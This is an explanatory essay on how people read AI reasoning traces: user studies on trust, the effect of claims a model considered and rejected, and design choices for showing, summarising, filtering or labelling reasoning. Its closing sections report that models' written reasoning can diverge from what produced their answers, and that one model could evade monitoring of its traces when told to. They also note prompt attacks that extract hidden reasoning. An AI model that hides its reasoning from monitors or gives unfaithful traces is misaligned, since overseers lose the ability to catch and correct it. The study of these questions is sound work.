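Visible reasoning tends to raise trust. In the experiment by Fernandes and colleagues, average trust on a five-point scale was 3.61 with the answer only, 3.83 with a trace summary and 3.80 with the full trace. The summary raised trust by about 0.3 standard deviations. Trust was practically equal for the raw trace and the summary prepared for readers, although the raw trace should have gained more if candour were responsible.

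Trust didn't come with better performance. People solved an average of 6.18 of the ten problems when they saw only the model's answer, 6.11 with a summary of its reasoning and 5.46 with the full trace. All three groups thought they had solved about eight. After reading the reasoning, both the summary and full-trace groups rated their confidence in the model's answers at about 77 out of 100, although only five of the ten answers were correct.

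The lower score in the full-trace group has several possible causes. GPT-5 provides only summaries of its reasoning, so this group used gpt-oss-20b, an openly released model, while the other two groups used GPT-5. Fernandes and colleagues chose problems on which the two models performed equally well, but one model may still have written more confusing text. The full-trace group also had to press a button to see the answer. The comparison between the summary and answer-only groups is easier to interpret because both used the same model.

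Palod and colleagues asked participants to judge whether each AI answer was correct, and arranged for half of the answers to be wrong.

| What participants saw | Accepted correct answers | Accepted wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| Answer and full trace | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| Answer and trace summary | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| Answer and an explanation defending it | 74.0% | 58.0% |
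| Answer and arguments for and against it | 67.7% | 46.9% |

According to the study's abstract, traces make people accept answers whether or not they are correct. The table doesn't support this for full traces, because people who saw them accepted more of the correct answers but the same share of wrong ones. Each group had only 25 people and about 100 judgements of each kind, so a difference between two groups has a margin of error of roughly 14 points. The data therefore can't rule out that full traces lead people to accept more or fewer wrong answers.

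The comparison with the defending explanation is more relevant to candour. Another model wrote it afterwards to argue for the answer. The explanation raised acceptance of correct answers about as much as the trace did, so reasons evidently don't have to look private to persuade readers.

In a larger experiment, Chen, Gao and Liang (2025), in *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge*, had 752 people act as hiring managers. Participants studied ten past hiring decisions, then predicted whether new candidates would get the job, first alone and again after seeing an AI's recommendation. In the first 20 rounds, they knew each candidate's ratings for education and experience. In the last 20, they also had a rating for personality fit, and the researchers told them that the AI didn't have this rating.

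Some participants saw no reasoning, some saw one line of argument leading to the recommendation, and others saw three. People who saw no reasoning agreed with the AI in 88.7% of the early rounds and 77.3% of the later ones, compared with 90.7% and 81.7% for people who saw three lines of argument. One line had almost the same effect as three. The additional rating improved accuracy by 18.2 percentage points among people who saw no reasoning, but by only 15.0 among those who saw three lines.

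Reading the AI's reasons made people agree with its recommendation more, even when those reasons couldn't have covered a fact the readers knew to be important. Knowing that the AI had reasoned can't explain the difference, because the group that wasn't shown the reasoning saw a message saying "AI is thinking". But the researchers had shortened and tidied the model's original reasoning, and the study didn't vary how private it seemed. The result fits the candour hypothesis no better than the simpler idea that people find a recommendation more convincing when it comes with reasons.

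An experiment could separate the two explanations using Walster and Festinger's method. Researchers would give everyone the same text, but tell half that the model wrote it as working notes for itself and half that the model wrote it as an explanation for them. Chen, Fernandes, Palod and their colleagues all changed the text people saw, so they couldn't isolate the effect of its supposed audience.

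### Finding the model's view in the text

A reader who treats a trace as a candid opinion also has to work out which parts express that opinion. Lim and colleagues tested a similar task when they compared six layouts of GPT-5's reasoning and asked participants to mark where the reasoning shifted to a different interpretation or approach. Participants marked a shift in 45% to 64% of responses, depending on the layout. Even with the two layouts that separated a plan or template from its application, they marked no shift in about two in five responses.

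Participants also disagreed about which step led most directly to the answer. Agreement ranged from 0.11 to 0.37, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The texts were short, averaging fewer than four steps, and all ended with the correct answer. A full trace can run to thousands of words and change direction many times, so picking out the model's settled view should be considerably harder.

People did much better when there was a definite mistake to find. With plain step-by-step text, they located a planted error 95.5% of the time. So readers may be able to spot a false calculation in a trace but not tell whether the sentence about zinc was a conclusion or a passing thought.

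Missing content is harder to notice than wrong content. In *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), Park, Deng and colleagues showed 800 people a picture and description of a behaviour, along with a model's reasoning about whether the behaviour was morally acceptable. Each person judged one case. Some of the reasoning was sound, and the researchers had planted a flaw in the rest.

| Reasoning shown | People who reported an error | Trust in the system (1 to 7) |
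|---|---|---|
| Sound | 15.5% | 3.23 |
| A necessary step missing | 39.4% | 2.86 |
| A contradiction | 69.0% | 2.33 |
| An invented detail | 66.3% | 2.22 |

Some of the 39.4% probably reported errors without noticing the gap, because 15.5% of people reported errors even in sound reasoning. If the false alarm rate was the same in both groups, only about 28% noticed the gap. These participants had just answered a direct question about errors, which chatbot users seldom face.

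In this experiment, the reasoning itself was missing steps. A withheld claim, by contrast, appears in the reasoning but not in the answer, so a reader could find it by comparing the two. That takes effort, and few people seem to suspect a mismatch. When Fernandes and colleagues asked participants to rate how well the reasoning matched the final answer, the averages were 81 out of 100 for full traces and 77 for summaries.

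Two of Park's other results suggest that readers judge a trace partly by things unrelated to its honesty. People noticed fewer errors when the wording was confident (40.5%) than when it was neutral (47.0%), although they trusted the system equally. Trust was also closely related to agreement with the verdict (r = 0.82). A trace that recommends zinc, for example, may seem frank to a user who already believes in it and made up to a sceptic.

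### What the user studies leave unmeasured

None of these five experiments measured belief in a specific claim that appeared in the trace but not in the answer, so any estimate of the withholding effect from them would be a guess. Palod and colleagues asked about the answer as a whole, and Chen and colleagues showed only arguments that led to the recommendation. Park and colleagues measured agreement with a moral verdict, and Lim and colleagues asked how much people would rely on the reasoning.

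The data that Fernandes and colleagues collected might allow a rough first look at whether abandoned reasoning influences readers. Their full traces discussed several answer options, and the researchers logged both the conversations and each participant's choice. If participants who disagreed with the model tended to choose an option that it had favoured for a while in the trace and then dropped, the trace may have influenced them. But people and models can favour the same option independently, so the pattern could appear even if nobody had read the trace.

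A direct test would combine Walster and Festinger's method with the groups from the zinc example. Experimenters would vary how they describe the trace and whether people learn that the answer omitted the claim. The averages below are invented and use the same 0-to-100 scale, on which people who never saw the claim average 40.

| Description of the trace | No sign of the claim's later fate | Knows that the answer left it out | Withholding effect |
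|---|---|---|---|
| An explanation written for the user | 48 | 43 | −5 |
| Notes that the model wrote for itself | 52 | 51 | −1 |

In this example, apparent candour raises belief in the claim by 4 points before anyone knows about the omission. It also reduces how much the omission lowers belief, because people who take the trace for private notes see less reason to defer to the answer. The withheld claim is therefore 8 points more credible in the second row than in the first. But withholding lowers belief in both rows, so candour makes people believe the claim more without making them believe it *because* the answer left it out. Withholding would have raised belief only if the figure of 51 were higher than 52.

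The 8-point gap between the two groups that knew about the omission is an effect of the description. Researchers who compared only those two groups might mistake it for evidence that people believe what a model hides.

### Whether readers would be right

The candour hypothesis is about how people react, and they can react that way for bad reasons. Whether a trace deserves the extra trust depends on how faithfully it reflects what produced the answer, and on whether a sentence in it expresses a view at all.

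In Young's experiments, the traces were a far better guide than the answers to whether a hint had influenced the models, although about one trace in eight didn't mention the hint.

Fernandes and colleagues, however, cite 2025 research showing that a model's written reasoning, or trace, can diverge from the internal computations that produce its answer. Palod and colleagues describe experiments from 2025 and 2026 in which whether the trace was correct was only loosely related to whether the answer was. Models could also answer correctly after producing traces that made no sense to a reader. If a model can answer correctly even when the words in its trace don't have their ordinary meaning, a fluent sentence is weak evidence that the model relied on what the sentence appears to say.

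This research bears on whether the claim about zinc influenced the answer, not on whether zinc works. A statement in the trace can be true or false whether or not the model relied on it. Readers who learn that traces are often unfaithful should be slower to conclude that the model believes what it wrote there, but they still need other evidence to judge whether the claim is true.

The second problem would remain even if every trace were perfectly faithful. The graduate students in the lounge were apparently telling each other what they thought, whereas much of a trace consists of possibilities that the model generates in order to check them. A faithful trace will therefore contain many claims the model never settled on. "Zinc might shorten a cold, so check the trials" can accurately record the model's work without being its opinion about zinc. When EXAONE-Deep interpreted the word "some",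 for instance, the reading it favoured early in the trace was usually not its final one.

Conversation gives people little practice in ignoring such possibilities. Swann, Giuliano and Wegner (1982), in *Where Leading Questions Can Lead*, argue that when someone asks a leading question, observers infer that the questioner had some evidence for asking it, and then treat the question itself as evidence about the person answering. A reader who finds zinc in a trace may similarly assume that the model had a reason to bring it up. This inference is often sensible with people, because raising a possibility takes effort and a silly one can be embarrassing. A model can very easily list ten remedies, so the appearance of one of them means much less.

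The arithmetic from the suppression inference shows how much the distinction matters. Suppose a user thinks there is a 30% chance that zinc works, which is odds of 3 to 7. If the sentence in the trace is a considered view, the model might write it 60% of the time if zinc works and 20% of the time if it doesn't. Reading it would then triple the odds to 9 to 7, raising belief to 56%. If the model is only listing possibilities, it might write the sentence half of the time either way, so the sentence would be no evidence and belief should stay at 30%.

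A user who finds the two possibilities equally likely should average the probabilities. This gives a 55% chance that the model writes the sentence if the sentence is true and a 35% chance if it is false, so the user's belief should rise to about 40%. Someone who takes every sentence in a trace as a candid opinion will end up at 56%.

The omission now becomes informative, because considered views usually reach the answer and passing possibilities usually don't. Suppose that answers leave out 20% of the former and 90% of the latter, whether or not the claims are true. The probability that the model writes the sentence and then omits it is:

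- if zinc works: 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.285
- if it doesn't: 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.245

The odds become 3 × 0.285 to 7 × 0.245, and belief falls from 40% to 33%. This reader ends up 3 points above someone who never saw the sentence (the exposure effect) but 7 points below someone who saw it and doesn't know about the omission (the withholding effect). Even though the model in this example never filters claims by their truth when it writes the answer, the omission lowers belief because the reader infers from it that the sentence was probably never an opinion.

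The inference is different when the trace plainly reaches one conclusion and the answer gives another, as sometimes happened when Li and colleagues challenged Qwen3-32B's correct answers. Readers could reasonably have taken the trace as the better statement of the model's view in those cases. But when Li and colleagues tried to regenerate answers from the traces, they found that the trace's conclusion was not always the more accurate one.

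## Design choices for showing, summarising and deleting reasoning

Readers can mistake a possibility mentioned in passing in a model's reasoning for the model's opinion only if they see that reasoning. Companies differ widely in how much reasoning they show, and their stated reasons have little to do with how it affects users' beliefs.

### What four companies showed in 2026

DeepSeek's *Thinking Mode*, a guide for programmers, describes an API that returns the full reasoning trace with the final answer. The equivalent guides from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google describe APIs that return a summary at most, and usually only on request.

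| Company | Most that the API returns | What it returns by default | As of |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Summary | No reasoning text | June 2026 |
| Anthropic | Summary | No reasoning text on newer models, a summary on some older ones | November 2026 |
| Google | Summary | No reasoning text | September 2026 |
| DeepSeek | Full trace | Full trace | August 2026 |

The developer of an app then decides how much of this to pass on to users.

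Anthropic used to show more of its models' reasoning. Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (April 2025) describes Claude 3.7 Sonnet as a model whose reasoning anyone could read, and calls such visible reasoning a boon for safety researchers. By November 2026, no setting in Anthropic's API returned the raw reasoning, and several Claude models might refuse a request to write out their reasoning in the answer.

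OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (September 2024) explained why the company hid the reasoning traces of o1, its first reasoning model. OpenAI wanted to be able to monitor the traces for signs of bad behaviour, which only works if the model can express its thoughts freely. The company therefore couldn't train the traces to follow its policies or please users, and it didn't want to display text that lacked this training. It also cited user experience and competitive advantage. To partly make up for hiding the traces, it trained the model to repeat any useful ideas from them in the answer. If that training works, most of what appears only in the trace should be material that users don't need.

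Since then, the companies have said more about distillation, in which a developer trains a weaker model on the output of a stronger one. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accuses DeepSeek and two other laboratories of collecting over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, considers the use of reasoning traces one of the most urgent forms of unauthorised distillation.

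On 20 November 2026, OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* presented protecting exact reasoning traces as a cybersecurity matter. *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* (O'Shei, 2026) reports that the company found that models trained on exact traces did better at coding and defensive security work than models trained on summaries. In OpenAI's own tests, attempts to extract hidden reasoning from earlier prompts succeeded 54.0% of the time with GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% with its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra.

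As of November 2026, Anthropic's guide says that summaries prevent misuse and that omitting them lets the answer start sooner. As of September 2026, Google's guide recommends reading summaries to find out why a response went wrong. DeepSeek's undated guide to an older model welcomed copying, saying that access to the trace lets users "view, display, and distill it".

One of these documents, OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* (30 September 2026), warns that extracted reasoning can reveal information withheld from the final answer. The concern is presumably that this information is accurate enough to be dangerous. It is a different problem if a reader believes a false claim that the model considered and dropped, and a display that solves one problem may not solve the other.

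### Two claims and seven options

Suppose someone taking the antibiotic amoxicillin asks whether they can also take paracetamol for a headache. In its reasoning trace, the model writes "paracetamol can stop amoxicillin from working", then looks for evidence and concludes there isn't any. It answers that the two are fine together, without mentioning the idea. Someone who remembers only the quoted sentence from the trace might go without the painkiller or, worse, skip doses of the antibiotic.

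Suppose a model writes in a reply that Chinese troops killed protesters in Beijing in June 1989, and a filter deletes the reply after the user has read it. The claim is true, so any fall in belief is a harm. With the drug claim, by contrast, a good display would lower belief to what it would have been if the user had never seen the trace.

Nobody appears to have measured belief in a withheld claim under any of the options in the table, so most of the table's predictions are extrapolations from other settings.

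| Option | Expected effect on belief in a withheld claim | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Full trace | Repetition and apparent candour raise it | Extrapolation from experiments on trivia and overheard speech |
| Summary | Lower if the summary drops the claim, higher if it drops only the rejection | Extrapolation; user studies measured trust in answers |
| Trace collapsed until opened | Repetition affects fewer people | Arithmetic, but the share who open it is uncertain |
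| No trace | No exposure to claims in the trace | True by definition |
| Filtering before display | No exposure, and no visible deletion to resent or interpret | True by definition for exposure; extrapolation for the rest |
| Marking a claim as rejected, with the reason | Weakens repetition, continued influence and suspicion | Extrapolation from experiments on labels and on excluded evidence |
| Saying in the answer what is missing and why | Weakens suspicion, but exposes more people to the claim | Extrapolation; one experiment on a similar interface measured trust |

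### Showing more or less of the trace

A full trace may repeat the drug claim several times before the model rejects it. The trace also looks more private than a summary, which could make the claim seem more sincere. But it includes the model's reasons for rejecting the claim, which a pharmacist could evaluate.

Most people who ask this question aren't pharmacists. Palod and colleagues found that traces and summaries seemed to help participants most on exam problems they were familiar with. On problems they weren't confident they could solve, participants did best with arguments for and against the AI's answer. These results come from small groups, and they are direct evidence about how people judge answers but only indirect evidence about how people treat a single claim in the trace.

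A full reasoning trace that mentions the 1989 massacre is useful if the filter doesn't delete it, because the user can go back and reread the fact. In AIthropology Lab's test, DeepSeek's app removed the reasoning as well as the answer.

Whether a summary helps with the drug claim may depend on when the software writes it. Google's API can return a single summary at the end or several partial summaries while the model is still working. With partial summaries, the user may read that paracetamol might interfere with amoxicillin before the model has checked the idea, then look away until the answer arrives. A summary written at the end can leave the idea out, or put the claim and the verdict in one sentence, but users have nothing to read while they wait.

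Anthropic says its summaries preserve the key ideas of the model's thinking. A suspected drug interaction could easily count as a key idea, while the model's rejection of it might take up only half a line and be left out. A company could measure this by planting rejected claims in traces and counting how many appear in the summary without their rejection. Planting true political facts in the same way would show whether the summarising model removes them, which users could hardly detect themselves.

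Collapsing the trace behind a button means fewer people see either claim. If the exposure effect is +5 points, as in the invented zinc experiment, and only one user in ten opens the trace, the average effect across all users is +0.5 points. The people who open it will also differ from the rest. Those who want to check the answer are already thinking about accuracy, which tends to weaken the effect of repetition, while those who want to find out what the company is hiding may be more likely to believe whatever is there.

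If users see no trace, they can't pick up the false drug interaction from it. But they also lose the trace when it is better than the answer, as when a model under pressure reasons its way to the correct option and then gives the wrong one. OpenAI trains the model to repeat useful ideas in the answer to limit this loss, but that can't help if the model leaves out a true claim because of a policy.

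### Checking text before it appears

A service can avoid visible deletion by holding text back until a filter has checked it. This stops the user from reading about the massacre, but it does nothing about the drug interaction, because a filter that looks for forbidden content doesn't check pharmacology.

Filtering text before it is displayed removes most of the reasons for a positive withholding effect. The user doesn't lose a paragraph they were reading, has nothing to screenshot, and has less reason to suspect that the model had written something true. This is an advantage when the filter removes instructions for a weapon, but when it removes history, visible deletion is less harmful because the user has at least read the fact and can draw a conclusion from its disappearance. Outsiders would also learn less, since the deletions that Ablove and colleagues recorded would have looked like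 ordinary refusals if the filter had acted first.

Software can filter text before showing it and still avoid a long wait or a blank reply. It can check one sentence or paragraph at a time and stop at the first that breaks a rule, leaving everything before it on the screen, as Google AI Studio's filter reportedly once did. In the case of the Chinese Nobel laureates, the scientists' names would have stayed visible. A notice could then tell the user that some text is missing.

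### Marking a rejected claim

In the paracetamol example, the software could attach a note to the sentence in the trace: "Checked and rejected. No evidence that paracetamol affects amoxicillin." The reader would no longer have to find the rejection forty lines later or work out what it referred to. The note would also explain why the answer left the claim out, so readers would have little reason to suspect the company of hiding something.

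The note should give a reason that bears on whether the claim is true, since a reason to doubt a confession influenced mock jurors more than a rule against using the confession did. Even then, the claim may keep some influence, because clear labels have had mixed results in experiments on repetition.

Palod and colleagues came closest to testing a display that includes the case against a claim, although the claim in their study was the AI's answer. People who saw arguments for and against an answer accepted fewer wrong answers than any other group, but the difference could be due to chance.

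Putting the same note on the sentence about the massacre would be a lie, and readers would probably believe it. In *Fake Claims of Fake News*, Freeze and colleagues (2021) found that people who read an accurate news report and were then wrongly warned that it contained misinformation considered it less credible. Notes therefore have to distinguish claims that the model checked and found false from text that a filter removed under a rule. If the filter hasn't assessed accuracy, the only justified note is one such as "Removed automatically. Not checked for accuracy."

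### Mentioning the omission in the answer

Users who never open a trace won't see a note inside it, so the answer itself could mention what is missing. *PaperTrail* (Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues, 2026) describes software for researchers that answers questions about scientific papers. It splits the papers and the AI's answer into single claims, matches them, and marks claims in the answer that the papers don't support and claims in the papers that the answer leaves out. In principle, software could compare a trace with an answer in the same way.

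Twenty-six researchers used PaperTrail for one task and an ordinary interface with source citations for another. In both, they questioned an AI and then edited text it had written. They trusted the AI significantly less after using PaperTrail, but relied on its text just as much, as measured by how many characters they changed. They liked the idea of the extra detail but found it cluttered the screen, and they were short of time.

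The experiment tested markings for omissions and unsupported claims together, so the effect of marking omissions alone is unknown. It also didn't measure whether people believed the omitted claims, which came from published papers rather than from the AI's own reasoning. The result is still a reason not to mark everything. Most claims that appear only in a reasoning trace were left out of the answer to keep it short, and listing them all would make the few important ones hard to find.

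Another drawback of correcting the drug claim in the answer is that it introduces the claim to people who never opened the trace. Suppose 1,000 people ask the question and 100 of them open the trace. As in the zinc example, reading the claim with no sign of what later happened to it raises belief by 8 points. Suppose a claim followed at once by a clear denial still raises belief by 1 point.

| What happens | People exposed | Rise per person | Total rise |
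|---|---|---|---|
| 100 people open the trace, and the answer doesn't mention the claim | 100 | 8 | 800 |
| The answer tells all 1,000 that the claim is false | 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 |
| All 1,000 see the trace, and the answer doesn't mention the claim | 1,000 | 8 | 8,000 |

A correction in the answer would then do slightly more harm than good if the trace is behind a button, but far more good than harm if everyone sees the trace. The 1 point is a guess. The true figure could be zero or negative, since cues that a statement is false lowered belief slightly on average in the experiments that Ye and colleagues pooled. If it is, the correction is worth making whether or not the trace is behind a button. The correction is also worth making if many people have already heard the claim elsewhere. Otherwise, it seems better to put the correction in the trace, where only people who have seen the claim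 will read it.

In the massacre example, the explanation belongs in the answer. A sentence such as "A filter removed part of this reply because of a rule about political content, not because it was inaccurate" gives users no reason to doubt what they read. They also don't have to guess whether the text was censored or corrected. But a service that removes political facts to satisfy a government is unlikely to admit it, even though its users most need to be told.

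### When unmarked claims look verified

If a display marks some claims as rejected, readers may assume that the others passed a check. Pennycook, Bear and colleagues (2020) named this the implied truth effect. In their first experiment, 5,271 Americans rated the accuracy of news headlines. People believed a false headline somewhat less when it carried a warning that fact-checkers disputed it. But people who saw warnings on some headlines rated the unmarked false ones as slightly more accurate than a control group did.

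In a second experiment, 1,568 people said which headlines they would consider sharing on social media.

| Labels that people saw | Would share false headlines marked false | Would share unmarked false headlines |
|---|---|---|
| None | (none marked) | 30% |
| "False" on some false headlines | 16% | 36% |
| "False" on some false headlines and "true" on some true ones | 14% | 27% |

In the second row, a label reduced sharing of a false headline by 14 percentage points, and the absence of a label increased it by 6. If those effects stayed the same however many headlines had labels, labelling would reduce the total sharing of false headlines only if it covered more than 30% of them (0.3 × 14 = 0.7 × 6). But the effects would probably change, since readers can infer little from a missing label when only one headline in a hundred has one.

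Clayton and colleagues (2020), in *Real Solutions for Fake News?*, did not find the implied truth effect. In their experiment, tags reading "disputed" or "rated false" lowered belief in the headlines that carried them, but didn't change how accurate people thought the untagged headlines were. The effect is therefore small and doesn't always appear, at least for news.

Marking some claims as false could raise belief in the unmarked ones more in a reasoning trace than on Facebook. Facebook users know that fact-checkers can't read everything, but someone who sees a note on one sentence of a trace might reasonably assume that the same system also checked the next. That assumption would be partly correct. Suppose a trace contains 20 claims that never reach the answer, 8 true and 12 false, and the model marks 8 of the false ones as rejected. Of the 12 unmarked claims, 67% are true, compared with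 40% of the original 20. A reader who believes the unmarked claims more will be right on average, but will also give more credit to the four false claims the model missed, and will accept all four if they think the model checked everything.

The third row of the table suggests a remedy. When some true headlines had their own label, people no longer took the absence of a label as approval, and they shared unlabelled false headlines slightly less than when no headlines had labels. A trace could likewise distinguish claims that the model checked and kept, claims that it checked and rejected, and claims that it didn't check. This would help only if "checked" meant something definite, for instance that the model had opened a source and compared the claim with it. If the model could write "checked" without doing so, the label would make false claims look verified.

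### Hidden reasoning and outside scrutiny

Companies that hide reasoning traces can look as if they have something to conceal. Users generally know the traces exist, partly because they pay for them. Anthropic, for example, bills developers for every reasoning token even when it returns none of the text. Programmers complained about hidden traces from the start. In *Notes on OpenAI’s new o1 chain-of-thought models*, Willison was "not at all happy" with OpenAI's decision to hide them, and read the company's reference to competitive advantage as a wish to stop rivals from training on its work.

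The experiments with black bars on crash documents suggest that users would feel some of this suspicion, but not much. An answer with no reasoning trace is more like a document with no bars than one full of them, though a message such as "thinking" reminds the user that something is missing. People trust answers slightly less when no reasoning is shown, but the experiments that found this didn't measure whether participants suspected concealment.

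The loss of scrutiny is a more serious objection. O'Shei argues that the trace often gives the first sign that an automated process is going wrong, and that without it a bad process runs longer before anyone notices. A user whose AI agent is about to delete the wrong files needs to see that in the trace immediately, not in an auditor's report months later. Researchers also need traces, since Qiu and colleagues' audit of DeepSeek and Young's study of unmentioned hints both depended on full traces, and neither method would work on a model whose maker returns only summaries.

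Companies could give auditors and researchers full traces while showing ordinary users a summary or nothing. Users would then not see the false drug interaction, and someone outside the company could still find out whether the model drops political facts. OpenAI's original argument implies that hiding traces from users can even make the traces more useful to overseers. A company that shows traces to millions of people will want them to be polite and free of forbidden content, but a trace trained to look acceptable is worse evidence of what the model is doing. In an early discussion of visible reasoning, Anthropic raised a similar possibility, that models might think differently if they learned in training that their thoughts would be displayed, though it called this much more speculative. It also warned that attackers could use visible reasoning to plan better ways around a model's safeguards.

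Giving auditors separate access has limits. If the company chooses the auditors and the samples they see, it can keep out the people most likely to find fault. A few auditors can't cover the range of subjects that millions of users ask about. The public learned of DeepSeek's vanishing answers because ordinary users and journalists saw them. An auditor's access also doesn't help a user who wants to know what happened in a particular conversation.

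Encrypted reasoning may solve that last problem. Anthropic's API already returns an encrypted copy of the full reasoning, which developers send back unread so that the model can continue its work. In a dispute, a developer could give this copy to an independent auditor who could decrypt it. The user would get an answer about their own case without the company publishing its traces, although the company would still have to cooperate.

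*Astra appears to think without showing its work* (Constantin, 2026) reports that a 2025 position paper, co-written by OpenAI's chief scientist, asked developers to evaluate and report how well others can monitor their models' reasoning. Under the EU's code of practice, developers file this report with the AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models. The report could alert officials if reasoning becomes less readable, but it wouldn't give users or independent researchers a reasoning trace to read.

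Auditors with full access may also find less in the traces than they used to. The Information's *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns* reports that a technique that improved Astra's performance also leaves less of the model's thinking visible. OpenAI found, in its safety overview of GPT-6 Astra, that models of this class could evade its monitoring of their traces under adversarial conditions, mostly when testers instructed them to try. It found no sign of models hiding reasoning inside ordinary-looking text, and called keeping traces open to monitoring a core research goal. If more of the reasoning moves out of written text, users will see fewer abandoned claims, such as those about paracetamol, and auditors will have less evidence of why a model left something out.
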